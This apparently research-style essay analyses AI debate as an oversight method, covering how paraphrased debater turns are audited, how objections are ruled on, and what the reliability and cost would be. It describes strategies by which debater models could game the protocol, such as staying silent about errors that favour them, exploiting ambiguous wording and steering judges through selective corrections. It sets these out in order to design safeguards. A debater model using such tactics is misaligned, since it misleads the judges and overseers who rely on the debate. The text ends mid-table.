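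The limit on failed objections also restricts how often a debater can make unfounded objections in the hope that one succeeds. If the checker wrongly upholds 10% of unfounded objections and its rulings are independent, a debater allowed three failures has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting at least one bad correction accepted. With ten failures allowed, the chance rises to 65%.

### Errors that help the author

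A debate has one winner, so a rewriting error that lowers one debater's chance of winning by 10 points raises the other's by 10. Exactly one debater therefore has a reason to contest any error that affects the odds. The debater who wrote the turn will contest an error that weakens it, and the opponent will contest one that strengthens it.

If only the author of a turn could object to its paraphrase, corrections would leave the transcript biased toward exaggerating the debaters' arguments. Suppose a paraphraser makes ten errors, five that strengthen the turn they appear in and five that weaken it. If authors get four of the weakening errors corrected, the transcript keeps five errors that strengthen a turn and only one that weakens a turn.

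Even when both debaters can object, only the one hurt by an error has an incentive to report it. If debaters notice 70% of the material errors that hurt them, the other 30% go uncontested, even if their opponents noticed every one. The overseer therefore can't treat the two debaters as independent checks on the same error.

A debater can also exploit ambiguity by writing a sentence with two readings and objecting if the paraphraser chooses the one less useful to it. The checker should therefore compare the disputed span of the paraphrase with the debater's original words and ignore what the debater says it meant. If the original allows both readings, the correction should too.

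### What economic theory supports

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which someone must make a decision using information from people who care about the outcome. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986), the parties can withhold information, but the decision-maker can verify whatever they provide. A strategically sophisticated decision-maker who is well informed about the issue and the parties' interests may not need competition between the parties to learn everything relevant. Such a person can infer that a party is withholding information because it is unfavourable to that party's case.

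Competition is generally not enough for a less sophisticated or less informed decision-maker, but Milgrom and Roberts found that it can reduce or even remove the need for knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Debate meets that condition by design, since one side wins and the other loses. This is encouraging because a judge who already knew the subject well would have little need of a debate.

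The other condition, verifiable information, is only partly met. Anyone can verify that the original says "may have cut", but whether "cut" misrepresents it is a judgement, although an easy one here. With "cannot show" and "does not show", that judgement is what the debaters disagree about.

Penalties complicate the result further. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, each party can end up disclosing less if it expects the other to disclose more. This is because people with different initial beliefs each expect better information to bring others closer to their own view on average, so a party that expects the other to be forthcoming sees less to gain from disclosing something itself. Adding another informed party can therefore leave the decision-maker worse off.

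Objections only loosely match the disclosures that Kartik and colleagues study, because a debater is penalized only if the checker rejects its objection, while in their work disclosure itself carries the penalty. A debater loses little by making a well-founded objection if it gets its chance to object back when the objection is upheld. An overseer should still be wary of penalizing every objection, because that would be closer to the case where disclosures are substitutes.

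### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Computer science has a stronger guarantee for disputes about calculations. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) describe how a weak client can give the same calculation to several servers and get the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest. If two servers report different results, the client can compare their states halfway through the calculation. If the states match, the disagreement arose in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Repeating this halves the disputed stretch each time, so a dispute over a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The client then carries out the one remaining step to find out which server was wrong. The servers use short digital fingerprints of each state, so the client doesn't have to read it in full. A prototype for Windows programs worked on live cloud servers.

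A debater's objection directs the checker to one phrase, which can save a lot of work compared with checking a whole turn. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a conference schedule whose author claims it has no conflicts. If someone points out that Lee gives a keynote until 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, a single comparison is enough to reject the schedule. Without such a pointer, an organiser could test requirements at random. With 100 requirements and a 90% chance of carrying out each test correctly, the organiser would need more than 300 passed tests to limit the risk of accepting a schedule with a conflict to 5%.

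The same example shows why silence is weaker evidence than an objection. A debater can expose an error by pointing it out, but a lack of objections supports a rendered turn only as far as a debater would probably have noticed a mistake. Planted errors can also measure how likely debaters are to notice mistakes, provided the auditor removes any uncontested errors before the judge reads the turn.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and colleagues describe a debate protocol in which the challenger doesn't need to know which step is wrong. One debater, Alice, splits a claim into smaller ones, and her opponent, Bob, picks one to dispute. Suppose the claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. If Bob picks at random from the papers she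 lists as supporters, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a misreported one (1/6 ÷ 2/3). In ten independent tries, he would catch her about 94% of the time.

If Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one misreported paper could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules therefore let him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he does, she loses.

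A rendered turn is faithful only if every claim in it is. If one of its 20 claims is unfaithful, checking one claim at random finds the error one time in twenty. To object to a paraphrase, a debater has to recognise the error, and understanding how the argument fits together isn't enough.

Li and colleagues argue that people should distrust arguments that depend on every piece of evidence when they have to settle each piece by fuzzy judgement. That seems right for undecided objections. For example, a case is weak if it wins only when "cannot show" means more than "does not show". But applying the rule to every decisive detail would go too far, because the best argument against the invented drug depends on a single plain number.

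Their protocol also makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. The objection procedure does not, because a debater who sees an error in its own favour does better by saying nothing, and the overseer relies on the other debater to notice the error.

### When there is no smallest step

Two servers can always narrow their dispute to a step whose result follows from rules they both accept. If debaters disagree about "cannot show", their dispute is already about just two words. Narrowing it further wouldn't help, because they agree on what both texts contain and disagree about what a reader would take from them.

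Narrowing the dispute sometimes hides the error. If the paraphraser changes "so" to "also", a checker who sees only that word can't tell that the first claim is no longer given as a reason for the second. The objector has to mark both claims and the word between them. If the paraphraser has moved a qualification three sentences away, the objector may have to mark most of the turn. Local judgements can also be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

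Theories of debate mostly avoid this problem by treating human judgement as an oracle, which can answer any question and whose answers are correct by definition. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a 2024 protocol that makes this assumption. One debater states a probability for each step of a long computation, and the other may stop at any step and dispute that probability. The judge checks only the disputed step, by drawing repeated independent samples, and whoever is right about it wins the whole debate.

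The formula for the number of samples comes from a proof, and it gives at least 20 million when the constant that measures the computation's sensitivity is set to 1. Even unlimited sampling wouldn't settle a dispute about meaning. If 60% of readers take "cannot show" as the stronger phrase, asking more readers will measure that percentage more precisely without establishing that the phrase is stronger.

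The stakes in that protocol would also be too high for paraphrases. A challenger who would otherwise have a 60% chance of winning gains 40 percentage points if the ruling goes its way and loses 60 if it doesn't, so it should object only if it is more than 60% sure of a favorable ruling. Many valid objections about hedges and scope would not meet that threshold.

Zhang and colleagues restrict their guarantees to claims that are definitely true or false, leaving out contested judgements. They also warn that checking a formal version of a claim doesn't show that the formal version represents the original wording. In debate, the checker has to judge that correspondence. The theory therefore gives good support to objections about numbers, quotations and deleted qualifications, but much less to objections about tone or implication. Undecided cases can go to the judge as a fallback, but how much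 this helps depends on how well judges use two competing versions.

### Objections to the procedure

#### It reopens a channel for persuasion

Whenever a correction is upheld, the judge reads words that a debater wrote. The debater also chooses which errors to correct, and a selection of true statements can itself be persuasive. In Liu and colleagues' debates, each side opened with facts selected to favour its case, without interpreting them. Holland and colleagues show that a debater in their model can bias its reports slightly without reducing its chance of winning. These biases can carry information about a matter outside the debate, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

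A correction of a few words, in neutral style and approved by a checker, leaves much less room for rhetoric than a full turn. But many corrections, each acceptable alone, could all favor the same side. Holland and colleagues propose a check for discrepancies that persist across several rounds, and a checker could similarly review all of one debater's corrections together. The overseer could also let debaters only point out errors and have the paraphraser write the corrections. That would remove most of the debaters' opportunity to add rhetoric, but it would mean trusting the model that made the mistake to fix it.

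#### It favours the more skilled debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Unequal ability would bias which errors get corrected through objections. Suppose rewriting introduces ten errors, five hurting each side, and the stronger debater gets 90% of its five corrected while the weaker gets 50%. On average, 0.5 errors remain against the stronger side and 2.5 against the weaker. The total falls from ten to three, but the remaining errors favour the stronger side.

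Using two copies of the same model reduces the gap between the debaters. The overseer could also give the weaker side an assistant that looks for errors. Chen and colleagues instead remove the second debater and let the verifier spot-check the answers behind a result. This works if the result would stay the same even if a small share of the answers were wrong. A verdict that depends on one missing dropout figure doesn't meet that condition, so it still needs someone with a reason to look for the figure.

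#### Neither side may notice an error

Models tend to make the same mistakes, so both debaters may overlook an error, and giving them more time to object wouldn't help. Random checks by someone else will find some of these errors. Zhang and colleagues combine targeted and random checks: the verifier follows up suspicious points but reserves a fixed probability in each round for a random check. In debate, the auditor could send a fixed share of uncontested turns, chosen at random, to a checker. Debaters would then find most of the errors they can recognise, and the auditor could use the random checks to estimate how many remain.

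#### It adds delay

The judge and the opponent have to wait while the debaters read each rendered turn. Models take seconds to read 150 words in two versions, and the checker only has to work when someone objects. A human checker could hold up a debate for much longer. Letting the debate continue during the check would save time, but the opponent might reply to wording that the checker then changes.

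The allowance limits only failed objections, so if the paraphraser is poor, debaters could still slow every debate by raising many valid ones. In that case the overseer should replace the paraphraser, using the record of upheld objections as evidence.

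## Studies with judges, debaters and authors

A debater's objection only helps if the debater recognises the error and the checker compares the rewrite with the original instead of trusting the debater. Experiments with judges, debaters and authors give some idea of how often that happens. The evidence is indirect because the experiments involve either rewritten text from outside debates or debates whose arguments weren't rewritten.

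### Disguising who wrote an answer

Models tend to prefer their own answers when they act as judges. One remedy is to rewrite the answers so that the judge can't recognise its own. *Beyond the Surface* used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite answers in a common style, and found that this reduced the bias but didn't remove it. To check that the rewrites kept the original content, the researchers had another model turn one model's answers and their rewrites into lists of numbers that represent meaning. They then plotted the two sets, which largely overlapped.

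That is weak evidence of faithful rewriting. The similarity metrics in LexFlip compare the same kind of lists, and their scores barely changed when an edit reversed a legal duty. The plot would probably look much the same if the rewriter had changed "may" to "must" throughout.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested light and heavy disguises of an answer's authorship. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's, with access to the passage. The researchers kept only pairs with one right answer and one wrong one, so they could tell when a judge had wrongly favoured its own answer.

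For the light disguise, a model from outside the group replaced two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then chose their own wrong answers less often. For four additional judges, accuracy on questions they had answered wrongly themselves rose by 3.2 to 6.7 percentage points. Thirty annotators compared 500 answers with their altered versions, with five annotators per pair, and found no difference in quality. This check could have missed an altered answer that was equally good but made a slightly different claim.

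For the heavy disguise, the judge paraphrased the other model's answer, so both answers were in the judge's own style. This backfired, because judges recognised their own answers more often than before and preferred their own wrong answers more. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when style no longer separates two answers, the judge picks the one it agrees with.

Unfaithful paraphrasing could also explain the result. The judge was paraphrasing an argument for an option it had not chosen, and a model may weaken such an argument when rewriting it. Mahbub and Feng report human checks of the synonym swaps but not of the full paraphrases, so the experiment can't rule this out. An overseer can reduce the risk by using a different model from the judge's to paraphrase. But Mahbub and Feng's own explanation, if right, applies to any paraphraser, because removing style may make the verdict depend more on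 what the judge already believed.

A smaller experiment used computer programs, for which there is a much better test of meaning. A separate model restyled solutions to coding problems, and the researchers ran the old and new versions on the same test cases. They discarded the restyled programs that gave different results, about 2% of the total. With the rest, the two judges' accuracy rose or stayed the same against every rival model. No such test exists for arguments, and the 2% figure is weak evidence of how often a paraphraser would change one. The experiment does show that a capable model with clear instructions to preserve the logic sometimes fails to.

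### Peer reviews before and after rewriting

The largest of these experiments, in *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026), examined the scores that models give to peer reviews of scientific papers. It compared 674 human-written reviews for two machine-learning conferences with 4,044 rewrites of them by language models. The rewrites were meant to change the wording but keep each review's judgements, arguments and recommendations. GPT-5-mini then scored the originals and rewrites on 29 measures of content, such as how deep or constructive the review was. The study left out measures of style.

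The scores shifted by more than chance would explain on 23 of the 29 measures. They should have stayed the same if they reflected only content.

| Measure | Scale | Average change after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0 to 5 | +0.38 |
| Overall score | 0 to 100 | +5.57 |
| Analytical depth, scored against a human-written review | 1 to 10 | −1.19 |
| Actionability score | 0 to 1 | +0.001 |

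With more than 4,000 pairs, even a trivial shift can be statistically significant, so the researchers also tested whether each shift was small enough to ignore. Only seven measures passed. Most of these were fairly concrete, such as the number of insights in the review or whether it criticised the methods. Even this result depends somewhat on the judge, since four of the seven were classified differently when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the scoring.

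Rewriting mostly raised scores when the judge read a review by itself, and lowered them when the judge compared it with a human-written one. A debate judge always compares two sides, so if the paraphraser rewrites one debater's turns more thoroughly than the other's, the difference in style could affect the verdict in ways that are hard to predict. The audit should therefore check that both sides' turns ended up in the same style and that each kept its meaning.

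The result for concrete measures also suggests that judges may reach more consistent verdicts if they are asked which of the opponent's claims a debater answered, and with what evidence, rather than who argued better. Nobody has tested this on rewritten debates.

#### Whether the reviews kept their meaning

Three graduate students checked 50 of the pairs, with two students reading each pair. They judged whether the original and the rewrite would give a paper's author essentially the same feedback. They answered yes 94% of the time, and the two readers agreed on 92% of the pairs. This means both readers accepted 45 pairs, both rejected one, and they disagreed on four.

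With one clear failure in 50, the true failure rate could be as high as 9%, by the same kind of 95% bound that applies to spot checks. The question was also lenient. An author gets roughly the same feedback from a reviewer who writes that an experiment "may be flawed" as from one who writes that it "is flawed", but the difference could matter in a debate.

Unfaithful rewrites still can't explain the main result. If a tenth of the rewrites had changed the content and caused the entire rise in comprehensiveness, each would have had to gain 3.8 points on a five-point scale, and the score changes would have varied almost three times as much as they did. The rise must have been spread over many reviews, most of which probably kept their meaning.

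### Verdicts that depend on wording

A change in wording that moves a score can also reverse a verdict. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied guard models, which judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe. They had a small language model paraphrase replies and counted how often at least one paraphrase of a reply received the opposite label.

At least one paraphrase flipped the label for 36% to 75% of the replies that a guard model had confidently labelled unsafe, depending on which of six guard models was used. The figure was below 1% for every model when the reply had been confidently labelled safe, and 24% to 83% when the reply was borderline.

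These figures are higher than the risk from a single rewrite, because a reply counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases flips the label. If each reply had ten paraphrases, each with an independent 7% chance of flipping the label, about half of the replies would count as flipped.

Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. The small model that wrote them also filtered out the unfaithful ones, but did so poorly. On a standard set of sentence pairs, people had rated only 64% of the pairs it accepted as very similar. One published example turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which raised the safety score from 0.21 to 0.90. The paraphrase lets in people with permission, whom the original would keep out. An audit of rewritten debate arguments ought to catch a change of scope like this.

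To avoid relying on the filter, Pinneri and Louizos also wrote two sets of 15 to 18 short replies by hand, one of refusals and one of agreements, and verified them. The guard models' scores still varied within these sets, but it is debatable whether the replies in a set all mean the same thing. The paper's opening example compares "I am sorry, I cannot answer that", which scored 0.98, with "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", which scored 0.41. Both decline to answer, but only the second implies that the user asked for something unsafe.

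So the size of the effect is uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists, because the peer-review study found something similar with different models and a better check of meaning. In a debate, two equally faithful renderings of a turn can both pass every audit and still lead to different verdicts. Audits miss this because they only compare texts. To detect it, the overseer can have the paraphraser produce several renderings of the same debate, audit them all, and give each to a fresh model judge. If the verdicts differ, the result depends on wording and deserves little confidence.

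Another remedy is to train the judge to give similar scores to all paraphrases of a reply. Pinneri and Louizos did this with six guard models. The average flip rate fell for all six, from 27.9% to 9.1% in one case, and accuracy on a separate safety test rose for five. Results on unfamiliar styles, such as legalese and pirate talk, were more mixed.

This kind of training depends on good paraphrases. After training, the two sentences about letting people in scored 0.12 and 0.44, so the guard model gave them the same label even though they mean different things. A debate judge trained on unfaithful paraphrases could learn to ignore the distinctions that decide debates.

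### Checking a debater's quotations

The best-tested way of verifying debaters' words is the tool that Khan and colleagues used in 2024 to check whether quotations exactly matched the source story.

To find out how much the tool helped, they ran debates with arguments alone, with quotations alone, and with both. A GPT-4-Turbo judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, since the debater defending the wrong answer could then invent a story to suit it. The researchers kept the arguments anyway because people find them more natural to read. Human judges also seem to have relied on quotations. Of the 16 who answered a survey partway through the project, 81% said they mostly used quotes to decide.

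This supports protecting quotations from the paraphraser and checking them with a program. It is less informative about paraphrased sentences, which a program can't check for an exact match. An exact match also doesn't show that a quotation is representative, and a debater can mislead by leaving out the next line.

Model judges sometimes gave credit to quotations labelled as unverified, despite instructions not to trust them. The system should therefore hold back a rendered turn that fails an audit until someone has corrected it, rather than send it to the judge with a warning.

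Khan and colleagues also read every transcript in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer, which happened in 12% of debates. In 67% of these, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the question, even though it had access to the whole story. In 25%, the judge had misread something or overlooked key evidence (a debate could have several causes). A debater that misses the best evidence for its own side may also fail to notice when a paraphraser drops it. The debater in the main experiment was GPT-4-Turbo, and current models are much stronger, so this may happen less often now.

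### Critics, rebuttals and judges who don't check

Elasky and colleagues studied how judges use criticism. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed, with reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judge received only the proposer's argument for its solution. They scored the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions.

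The researchers also examined the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate (points) | Judge verified, proposer only | Judge verified, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
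| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and neither of the last two differed reliably from zero. In those two pairings, the judge checked less often once a critic had spoken, and more often just summarised the critic's opinion. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking, while Qwen3-4B still checked about half the time. The critics in those pairings were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so copying them didn't help. Five pairings are too few to tell which of the two problems mattered more.

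A checker who rules on objections has a similar job, since it has everything it needs and a debater has just claimed that something is wrong. If it behaves like the judges in those two pairings, it will often repeat the complaint instead of comparing the phrases. Leaving arguments out of objections should help, but the checker would still know that someone sees a problem. The overseer could hide that too by mixing disputed pairs of phrases with undisputed ones without labelling them. The checker would then have to compare every pair, and its rulings on the undisputed pairs would show how often it finds errors that aren't there.

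Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. Khan and colleagues had found something similar with older models. In debates of up to six rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, while GPT-3.5-Turbo got clearly worse.

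Shorter debates would suit a system that rewrites its arguments, because there would be fewer turns to paraphrase and audit. The findings are also a reason not to let debaters argue back and forth about a disputed paraphrase, since a single, specific objection probably contains most of what the checker can use. But Elasky and colleagues measured only verdicts, and rebuttals might still be useful for training debaters.

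### Human judges and model judges

Some disputes will reach the judge, who has to compare two versions of a phrase. It is unclear whether this judge should be a person or a model. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about little-known scientific and technological developments, and recorded what judges believed before and after. Debate significantly raised human judges' accuracy, but their accuracy stayed roughly the same when a single model argued for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

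Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

These results suggest that a debate can move people away from a mistaken belief, and that models already answering most questions correctly may gain little or switch to some wrong answers. They don't show that people are better judges than models. The human judges had plenty of room to improve because the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Even after the debate, the human judges were right only 57.6% of the time, and both models were far more accurate than that throughout.

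The experiments with groups of judges are more useful for disputed rewrites. When people voted independently and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When panels of similar model judges discussed their answers, judges who started in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. When several checkers rule on a disputed phrase, it seems wise to collect their rulings before they see each other's.

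### Overconfident debaters

Penalties for failed objections work only if debaters can judge their chances realistically. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) found in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* that models overestimate their chances of winning a debate. Ten models took part in 60 three-round debates about policy and privately rated their chance of winning after each round. Since one side must lose, the two sides' ratings should add up to 100%, but each side's rating averaged about 73% at the start and 83% by the end. In more than 60% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or higher.

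The error persisted when models debated identical copies of themselves, where neither side had an advantage. Their average rating rose from 64% to 75%.

Debaters who are overconfident about whole debates may not be overconfident about single objections, but if they are, they will file objections that a realistic debater would not. Suppose an objection is worth filing only if its chance of success is above one in six. If the true chance is 10% but a debater estimates 30%, the debater will file it anyway. Raising the penalty would discourage some of these objections, but it would also discourage debaters who judge their chances correctly. Training on the results of past objections might correct the overconfidence, and the limit on failed objections contains the damage in the meantime.

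Debaters can also be too passive. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Such a debater may not contest a rendering that hurts its side. This matters even though its side is wrong, because nobody running a real debate knows in advance which side that is. If one side corrects errors in its renderings and the other doesn't, the overseer also can't treat silence as evidence that a rendering is faithful.

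### Authors who check versions of their own words

In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked fiction writers to assess model-written summaries of their own short stories. The stories had not appeared online, so the models could not have learned about them in training. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B each made faithfulness errors in more than half of their summaries, and all three had trouble with subtext, the meaning a story conveys without stating it. Ratings from models and other automatic scores did not agree well with the writers' ratings.

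The error rate doesn't carry over to debate, because those models are old and summarising a whole story is much harder than restating 150 words. The disagreement between writers and automatic scores is more relevant. A writer knows which detail the ending depends on and notices at once if it's missing, while an automatic checker gives that detail the same weight as any other. A debater has the same advantage over an entailment model, which can't detect that the argument about the drug trial depends on the dropout figure.

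Authors also know things that are not in the text, which makes their complaints harder to interpret. Suppose a writer meant a character to be lying, but the text doesn't make this clear. A summary that takes the character at their word will seem wrong to the writer, even though it is a fair reading and the fault may lie in the story.

Model debaters can also have something like unstated intentions. Khan and colleagues gave theirs a scratchpad for planning that neither the opponent nor the judge could see. A debater might plan there to cast doubt on the manufacturer's honesty, then write in its turn only that one of the three trials has been published. If the paraphraser keeps only that statement, the debater may object that its point is missing. The checker should reject the objection unless the original turn conveyed the doubt. The checker should not see the scratchpad, because a paraphrase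 that included the plan would give the judge an argument the debater never made.

In other settings, people have corrected a model's account of their views before anyone acted on it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question, and the model drafted a statement that the group might accept. The members criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased.

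This shows that large numbers of ordinary people can criticise a model's draft, and that a model can use their criticism. It doesn't test whether the draft represented each person accurately. The system looks for wording that a group can agree on, so a good statement may leave out part of what somebody believes. Someone might also criticise an accurate summary of the group's views because they don't share those views.

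A debater has a stronger motive to do the same, because a more favourable rendering helps it win. The fiction writers had no verdict at stake when they rated the summaries, so their complaints are better evidence of real errors than a debater's would be. The author's knowledge still helps in deciding where to look, and a complaint about a specific missing figure is easy to confirm. A complaint only that the rendering has lost the argument's force may be true, but the paraphraser was asked to remove that force.

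## What the audits buy: a worked estimate of reliability and cost

Every check costs money, slows the debate and flags some faithful turns. Whether a check is worth running depends on how many wrong verdicts it prevents. A rough estimate takes a few lines of arithmetic, but most of its inputs are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per debate (N) | 6 | Measured: the format in Liu and colleagues' study |
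| Share of turns with a material error (e) | 5% | Assumed |
| Chance that such an error makes a right verdict wrong (f) | 10% | Assumed |
| Detection rate (d), which is 1 minus the miss rate | 80% | Assumed |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | Assumed |
| Time for a person to review a flag | 3 minutes | Assumed |
| Reviewer's pay | $18 an hour | Measured: what Liu and colleagues paid judges |

The closest measurements of the two audit rates come from program specifications. In Amster and colleagues' benchmark, blind restatement missed at most 12% of the unfaithful specifications and disputed between 8% and 22% of the faithful ones, depending on the language. Most of the errors in that benchmark were planted, and a paraphraser's own errors are probably harder to spot, so 80% seems a reasonable guess for the share of unfaithful rewrites an audit would catch in debate.

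### Wrong verdicts with and without an audit

When the result is small, the share of debates in which rewriting causes a wrong verdict is roughly:

> N × e × f × (1 − d)

Without an audit, d is zero and the result is 6 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 3.0%. With an audit that detects 80% of errors, it falls to 0.6%. In 1,000 debates, that means 6 spoiled verdicts instead of 30.

An error can also turn a wrong verdict into a right one, so f has to be net of those cases. The formula also treats the errors that the audit misses and the ones it catches as equally harmful.

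Three percent is a lot compared with the accuracy gained from debate itself. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), reading a debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. Losing 3.0 points to rewriting would cancel more than two-fifths of a gain that size, and losing 0.6 points would cancel less than a tenth.

The 0.6% figure holds only if someone corrects every detected error. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of the real errors flagged, the audit catches 56% of all errors, and rewriting spoils 1.3% of verdicts.

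### Most flags are false

With six turns and a 5% error rate, a debate contains 0.3 material errors on average, and the audit flags 0.24 of them. It also flags 10% of the 5.7 faithful turns, or 0.57. About 70% of flags are therefore false, even though the audit classifies most turns correctly. At a false-alarm rate of 22%, 84% would be false.

As the paraphraser improves, real errors become rarer but false flags hardly do.

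| Error rate (e) | True flags per debate | False flags per debate | Share of flags that are false | Reviews per wrong verdict prevented | Cost of those reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.54 | 53% | 21 | $19 |
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.57 | 70% | 34 | $30 |
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.59 | 86% | 71 | $64 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.59 | 93% | 134 | $120 |

Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, tested a similar arrangement on questions with short answers. A model's answer was accepted automatically only if the same model repeated it under a different prompt and a model from another family also gave it. This sent 84% of the wrong answers to review, along with about 13% of the right ones. Only a third of the answers sent to review were right, because almost a quarter of all the answers were wrong. At a 5% error rate, the same rule would send three right answers to review for every wrong one.

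False flags can also do harm. Suppose a reviewer wrongly "corrects" 5% of the faithful turns that the audit flags, and each bad correction has the same 10% chance of spoiling the verdict. That adds about 0.3% to the share of spoiled verdicts, half as much as the errors the audit misses add. On these assumptions, the audit spoils more verdicts than it saves once the paraphraser's error rate falls below about 0.6%.

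### How often two checks miss the same error

If two checks each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, they jointly miss 4%. If they fail on the same turns, they jointly miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing. For anything in between, let m be the miss rate of each check and ρ the correlation between their misses:

> joint miss rate = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families, which labelled pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Errors were less correlated among the models that compared pairs of answers in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), but changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

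| Source of the correlation | Correlation (ρ) | Errors that both checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 0 | 4% |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, panels of five or more | 0.13 to 0.28 | 6% to 8% |
| Kohli, average pair | 0.391 | 10% |
| Kohli, most similar pair | 0.603 | 14% |
| Identical checks | 1 | 20% |

These correlations cover errors of every kind, including false alarms, so they only approximate the correlation between misses. Chejarla provides a more direct comparison using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The first answer was wrong 19.5% of the time, close to the 20% miss rate assumed here. When it was wrong, another sample from the same model repeated the mistake 72% of the time, the same model under a different prompt 54%, and a model from another family 44%. If two checks each miss 20% of faulty turns and overlap at these rates, both will miss about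 14%, 11% and 9% of faulty turns, respectively. The overlap could be worse in an audit, because two checks that miss a faulty turn both pass it, whereas two wrong answers on MMLU can differ and so reveal a problem.

About 10% therefore seems more likely than either 4% or 20%. The second check would then reduce spoiled verdicts from 0.6% to 0.3%, and would work best with a model from a different family. Adding many more models would help little, since even the 32 that Li and colleagues tested were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Even when all nine of Kohli's models gave the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time.

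### Which check should come first

If an audit flags a turn whenever either of two checks flags it, the audit misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. If the second check examines only the turns flagged by the first, and a person reviews only those flagged by both, the reviewer has less to do but more errors get through.

The table compares these arrangements, using a correlation of 0.39 for both misses and false alarms. The last row adds objections, assuming that debaters catch half of the errors the checks miss and file one unfounded objection every five debates.

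| Arrangement | Wrong verdicts caused by rewriting | Cases for a person, per debate | Share of cases that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 3.0% | 0 | – |
| Entailment score on every turn | 0.6% | 0.81 | 70% |
| Score and round trip on every turn, either can flag | 0.3% | 1.15 | 77% |
| Score on every turn, round trip on flagged turns only | 0.9% | 0.47 | 55% |
| The same, plus objections to any turn | 0.4% | 0.71 | 64% |

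Using the round trip as a filter almost halves the reviewer's work but raises the error rate. Objections can more than offset that increase, provided that debaters may contest turns the score did not flag, since those turns contain the errors it missed. Ruling on an objection should also take less time than a full review.

Chejarla's results show the danger of a weak first stage. One version of the test drew three answers from a single model and consulted a second model only if the three disagreed. It ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably than making all three fixed calls every time (AUC 0.795 versus 0.852), and it cost slightly more. A model's own samples often agree on a wrong answer, and in those cases the test did not consult the second model.

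The random sample should be separate from this sequence. Reading 2% of the turns that passed every check would add only about 20 seconds of human time per debate, and it would let the overseer measure e and d instead of assuming them.

### Money, minutes and delay

A 150-word turn is about 200 tokens, the units in which companies charge for text. With instructions, both versions of the turn and some of the earlier debate, a call might use 1,500 tokens of input and 300 of output. OpenAI lists prices for three sizes of its GPT-6 model, which give these costs for a six-turn debate:

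| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One call | Direct comparison, 6 calls | Blind restatement, 12 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0003 | $0.002 | $0.004 |
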